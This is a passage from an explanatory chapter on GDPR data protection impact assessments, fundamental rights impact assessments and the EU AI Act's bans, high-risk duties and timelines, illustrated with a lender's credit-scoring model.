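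In *The Law of Everything* (2018), the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argues that the definition of personal data is so broad that it will soon cover nearly all information. Her example is Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven where a project used sensors and weather data to study and influence visitors' behaviour. Because of this use, even rainfall there could count as personal data. The GDPR attaches demanding duties to all personal data, and Purtova doubts that anyone could fulfil or enforce them if they applied to everything.

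She wrote before *EDPS v SRB*, which only partly eases the worry. The relative approach takes some pseudonymised data outside the law for some recipients. But the Court also held that personal opinions are so closely linked to the person who expresses them that the EDPS did not need to examine their content, purpose or effects to establish that they related to that person. That makes it easy to classify a great deal of text as personal data.

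The GDPR also scales some of its duties to the risk, so a bar with a rain gauge would have lighter duties than a bank. Purtova's point about enforcement is harder to answer. A data-protection authority that took on medical advice, addictive design and evictions would need doctors, psychologists and housing lawyers as well as its current staff. Without them, it would probably deal with fewer of the access requests and data leaks that no other regulator handles.

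Purtova opposes narrowing the definition of personal data because that would remove protection from people who need it. She suggests that lawmakers look directly for remedies for "information-induced harms", whether or not the information is personal. The pensioner could then complain about the published default rates without showing that they were data about her. But information plays some part in almost every harm, including an eviction that follows bad advice from a friend, so lawmakers would still have to decide which harms a firm must answer for, and they could not use a definition of personal data to do so.

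## Impact assessments and what the AI Act adds

A firm can look for the harms an AI system might cause before using it, whether or not the firm would be legally liable for them. For risky processing of personal data, the GDPR requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The controller must identify who could be harmed, decide what to do about it and record its reasons. An ethicist advising the firm would recommend much the same procedure, but with more questions.

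### The lender's DPIA

Article 35 GDPR names three kinds of processing in particular that require a DPIA because of the high risk to people's rights:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, on which the controller bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of special category data or data on criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

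Credit scoring is a clear example of automated evaluation. Unlike Article 22, Article 35 is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender needs a DPIA even if an employee reconsiders every application.

According to Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, the controller has to do this while the project is still at the planning stage. The assessment needs at least four parts. In the lender's case they might look like this:

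1. A description of the processing and its purposes. The lender will run the vendor's model on each applicant's income, debts, payment history and past addresses to decide whether to lend.
2. An assessment of necessity and proportionality. The lender rejects the version of the model that also uses the time of night, because the tiny gain in accuracy does not justify the extra data.
3. An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms. Hackers could steal the files, a wrong address could cost someone a loan, and busy employees could accept whatever the model suggests.
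4. Measures to address the risks. The lender encrypts the files, asks applicants to confirm their addresses, and gives its reviewers the time and authority to overrule a score.

The assessor then repeats the steps, assuming the measures are in place, as Helbing's *Carrying Out a Data Protection Impact Assessment* explains. If the risk is still high, the lender must consult the data-protection authority before it starts the processing. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice, can extend that deadline by six weeks, and can forbid the processing. But the lender itself judges whether the remaining risk is high, and if it says yes, it may have to postpone the launch by months.

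Some firms must also have a data protection officer, for instance if their core activities involve monitoring people on a large scale. The controller must ask for her advice on the DPIA and may not dismiss her for doing her job. Her advice is not binding, so if she thinks the model should not use past addresses, the lender can overrule her, and it remains responsible for the result.

### Mantelero's broader assessment

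The best-known alternative is the human rights, ethical and social impact assessment that Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, proposes in *Beyond Data* (2022). The human-rights part examines each right a system might affect. The ethical and social part relies more on outside experts and the people concerned, because values differ between communities. One of his cases is a doll that talks with children over the internet. A DPIA would concentrate on the recordings of the children, but Mantelero also considers their freedom of thought, since whoever writes the doll's answers chooses the values in them.

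Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) adapted the approach to the AI Act. For each right, the assessor estimates how likely an adverse effect is and how many people are exposed, then how serious the effect would be and how hard to reverse. The Catalan data-protection authority, APDCAT, has released free software that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, 2026).

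A method offered to EU-funded researchers uses four levels of likelihood and severity and excludes numeric scores and averaging across rights, according to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026). Averaging can hide a serious problem. Suppose the lender rates its model's risk as low for data protection, consumer protection and access to a court, but very high for non-discrimination. If it turned the levels into numbers from 1 to 4, the average would be a reassuring 1.75.

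The table compares the lender's DPIA with a broader assessment in this spirit.

| Question | DPIA | Broader assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Should the product exist? | Asks whether the processing is necessary for a lawful purpose, and takes the purpose as given | Asks whether applicants would be better off with another kind of loan, or with none |
| Who bears the errors? | Requires the risks to data subjects, but no comparison with what the lender risks | Counts each kind of mistake and who pays for it |
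| Who was consulted? | The data protection officer, and data subjects "where appropriate" | Past applicants, including refused ones, and debt advisers |
| What would make the firm withdraw it? | Requires a review if the risk changes, but no stopping point | Sets a limit before launch |

Asking about errors would have shown the lender that, among the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, the model approved 50 people who would not repay and refused 170 who would. The lender sees the 50 in its accounts but never sees the 170, who bear most of the harm from these mistakes. The lender should set a stopping point before launch, when nobody's bonus depends on keeping the model. A suitable one might be to return to manual assessment if, for six months, the model wrongly refuses one group more than one and a half times as often as another.

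A thorough DPIA could cover some of this. Regulators read "rights and freedoms" as mainly data protection and privacy, but accept that the phrase can include other rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. DPIA forms tend to draw assessors' attention away from these other rights. For example, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines both kinds of assessment in 64 pages, but its DPIA part follows the GDPR's principles and rights heading by heading and covers fair processing in less than a page.

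The broader assessment also has weaknesses. The lender pays for it and can choose experts who like the product. Human rights don't cover every wrong, and it is debatable whether charging a desperate borrower 29% violates one. This is a good reason to include the ethical part of Mantelero's model, and Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), an advice note for researchers, still combines human rights and ethical assessment. But a firm has the most room to favour itself in the ethical part.

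### Firms with a data ethics function

Someone in the firm has to ask these questions, and Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024), in *Management Structures and Functions*, studied how companies organise that work. They conducted interviews between 2017 and 2019 and a survey in 2019. They interviewed only companies with a significant commitment to managing data ethics, and they think such companies were probably over-represented in the survey too.

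Most of the interviewed companies gave the task to their chief privacy officer or another privacy manager. Employees were already asking these managers about privacy, so they asked them about bias and manipulation too. One privacy manager said the team had become "the de facto ethics team". Hirsch and colleagues conclude that this happened "more by default than by design".

Other companies created new posts and committees. A data ethics officer is responsible for all data about people that could harm them, even if the data doesn't identify anyone, and for risks such as bias, manipulation and lost jobs. A data ethics committee decides the hardest cases and usually includes people from the legal, privacy, security and engineering teams and the business unit concerned. At least one company employed philosophers because lawyers focused on the legal implications and engineers on making something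 that worked.

These arrangements were rare even in a favourable sample. Only 17% of the surveyed companies had a data ethics officer, while almost 90% had a chief privacy officer. A third used a committee for formal reviews, and over 40% had only an informal process or none. More than half of the people in charge of ethical risks had a background in law or compliance.

Hirsch and colleagues describe data ethics as a strategic function. One chief executive told an officer to take "compliance" out of her title because the job was about customer trust. She found that product teams listened more once she talked about trust, and that the company then went much further than before. But the wish to win customers' trust gives the lender less reason to go beyond the law for applicants it has refused, who are not its customers, or for desperate borrowers, who may take the loan whether they trust it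 or not.

### Emotion recognition and other bans

The EU's AI Act imposes requirements on firms beyond those in the GDPR, including outright bans. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Article 5 prohibits, among other things, harmful manipulation, certain kinds of social scoring, and AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans have applied since February 2025.

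The ban on emotion recognition has no exception for consent, so the law, rather than two nervous employees, decides the ethical question of whether the lender should use wristbands to detect stress in its call-centre staff. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude general stress monitoring from the safety exception. The wristbands are therefore very probably illegal if AI interprets the readings.

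But the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. It doesn't cover software that searches employees' emails for signs of resentment, although other rules may apply. The lender may also analyse the voices of customers who call, but transparency duties that took effect on 2 August 2026 require it to tell them (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

Another ban could apply to the lender that charges desperate borrowers as much as they will accept. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities arising from someone's "specific social or economic situation", if it materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Borrowers who skip meals suffer significant harm. The lender would reply that it does not distort borrowers' behaviour, since they would have taken the loan anyway and the model only sets the price.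 The Commission's guidelines mention a similar but not identical practice, targeting people in severe financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory loans. If a court rejected the lender's argument, the AI Act would forbid a wrong that the GDPR may not cover.

### High-risk duties and their dates

The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud, but does not ban it. Some listed systems can avoid the classification if their providers judge that they pose no significant risk. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so the vendor cannot use it.

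As provider, the vendor will have to manage the model's risks, check its training data for bias, document and log how it works, and make it accurate, secure and suitable for human oversight. The lender, as deployer, will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the model, and tell applicants that it uses one. If the lender has reason to think the model endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it will have to stop using the model and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. These duties fill several gaps in the GDPR, especially on how well the model predicts.

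They do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below also draw on FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans, including emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
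| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties and the right to explanation |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (previously August 2027) |

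If a high-risk system is on the market before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to its type, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first copy went on the market, so the vendor could still sell an unchanged model in 2029. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030, but private firms have no such deadline. Two applicants could therefore receive the same wrong score in 2028, one from a new model with all the safeguards and one from an old model with few of them.

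### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and any firm that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary company that uses AI to choose between job applicants is exempt, although hiring is also a high-risk use.

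The lender's assessment will have to state:

- how it will use the model in its lending process;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which kinds of people and groups the model is likely to affect;
- what specific risks of harm they face;
- how people will oversee the model;
- what the lender will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is broader than a DPIA because it covers groups as well as individuals, and harm that does not come from a breach of data-protection rules. It would still be hard to include a pensioner who has no local supermarket because published default rates deterred one from opening, unless the lender counted her among the people its model affects.

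Article 27 does less well on the four questions in the earlier table. It requires the lender to consider who could be harmed and what to do about it, but not to ask whether the product should exist or to consult applicants. The lender must send its results to the market surveillance authority but does not need permission to go ahead. The Act also leaves Article 27 off its list of duties with EU-wide maximum fines, so national law sets the penalty for ignoring it.

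The July 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to their DPIA, or copy parts of it, where it already meets one of these requirements. This sensibly saves them from describing the same model twice. But a lender in a hurry may also copy the DPIA's risks, and so assess the theft of files without looking for the 170 people it wrongly refused. Much will depend on the official questionnaire, on which the Commission has sought comments (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have published their own guide, which aims to make the assessments useful for governance and keep them from becoming formal compliance exercises (CADE, *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*).

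### The right to explanation

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system if the decision significantly affects them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human is involved in the decision, whereas human involvement can remove the protection of Article 22 GDPR.

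The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The lender's applicants may gain little, because they can often rely on the GDPR or consumer credit rules. A job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read an AI system's ranking could gain much more.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. A firm could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain, and the text does not clearly settle the point.

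### What the Act leaves out

The Act regulates AI systems, which do not include scoring rules written entirely by people. If the lender replaced its model with a spreadsheet that deducts 30 points for moving home, it could refuse the same people without taking on any of the new duties. The Act also excludes military uses and regulates most ordinary AI lightly. For example, the lender's debt-advice chatbot must disclose that it is a machine, but it could meet that requirement and still give advice that gets a borrower evicted.

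Article 95 of the AI Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability, inclusive design, the protection of vulnerable people, and applicable parts of the EU's own ethics guidelines, which set out the seven requirements. The Act therefore leaves some of AI ethics outside its binding duties.

Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the firm to remove the danger. A manager therefore can't settle an ethical question about a system just by saying that it complies with the Act.

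Some managers will probably cite legal compliance as evidence that an AI system is ethical. The AI Act makes this easier than the GDPR does, because its stated purpose includes promoting "trustworthy" AI and high-risk systems will carry the CE mark, familiar from products such as toys and kettles. For credit scoring, the vendor checks its own compliance before applying the mark, but a lender could easily mistake the mark for an independent judgement that the model is fair.

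The companies that Hirsch and colleagues studied went beyond compliance partly because the law did not yet address bias or manipulation, and partly to prepare for future regulation. Now that the regulation exists, their ethics staff may spend their time documenting high-risk systems, and a chief executive may see less reason to pay for anything else. Companies could also comply only symbolically, by completing a questionnaire for every model without ever withdrawing one.

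Even so, equating ethics with the AI Act would be a less harmful mistake than equating it with the GDPR. A firm that did so would at least have tested whether its model works, looked for bias in the data and put someone competent in charge. The applicants in group B would be better off with a lender that had taken these steps than with one that had only encrypted their files.
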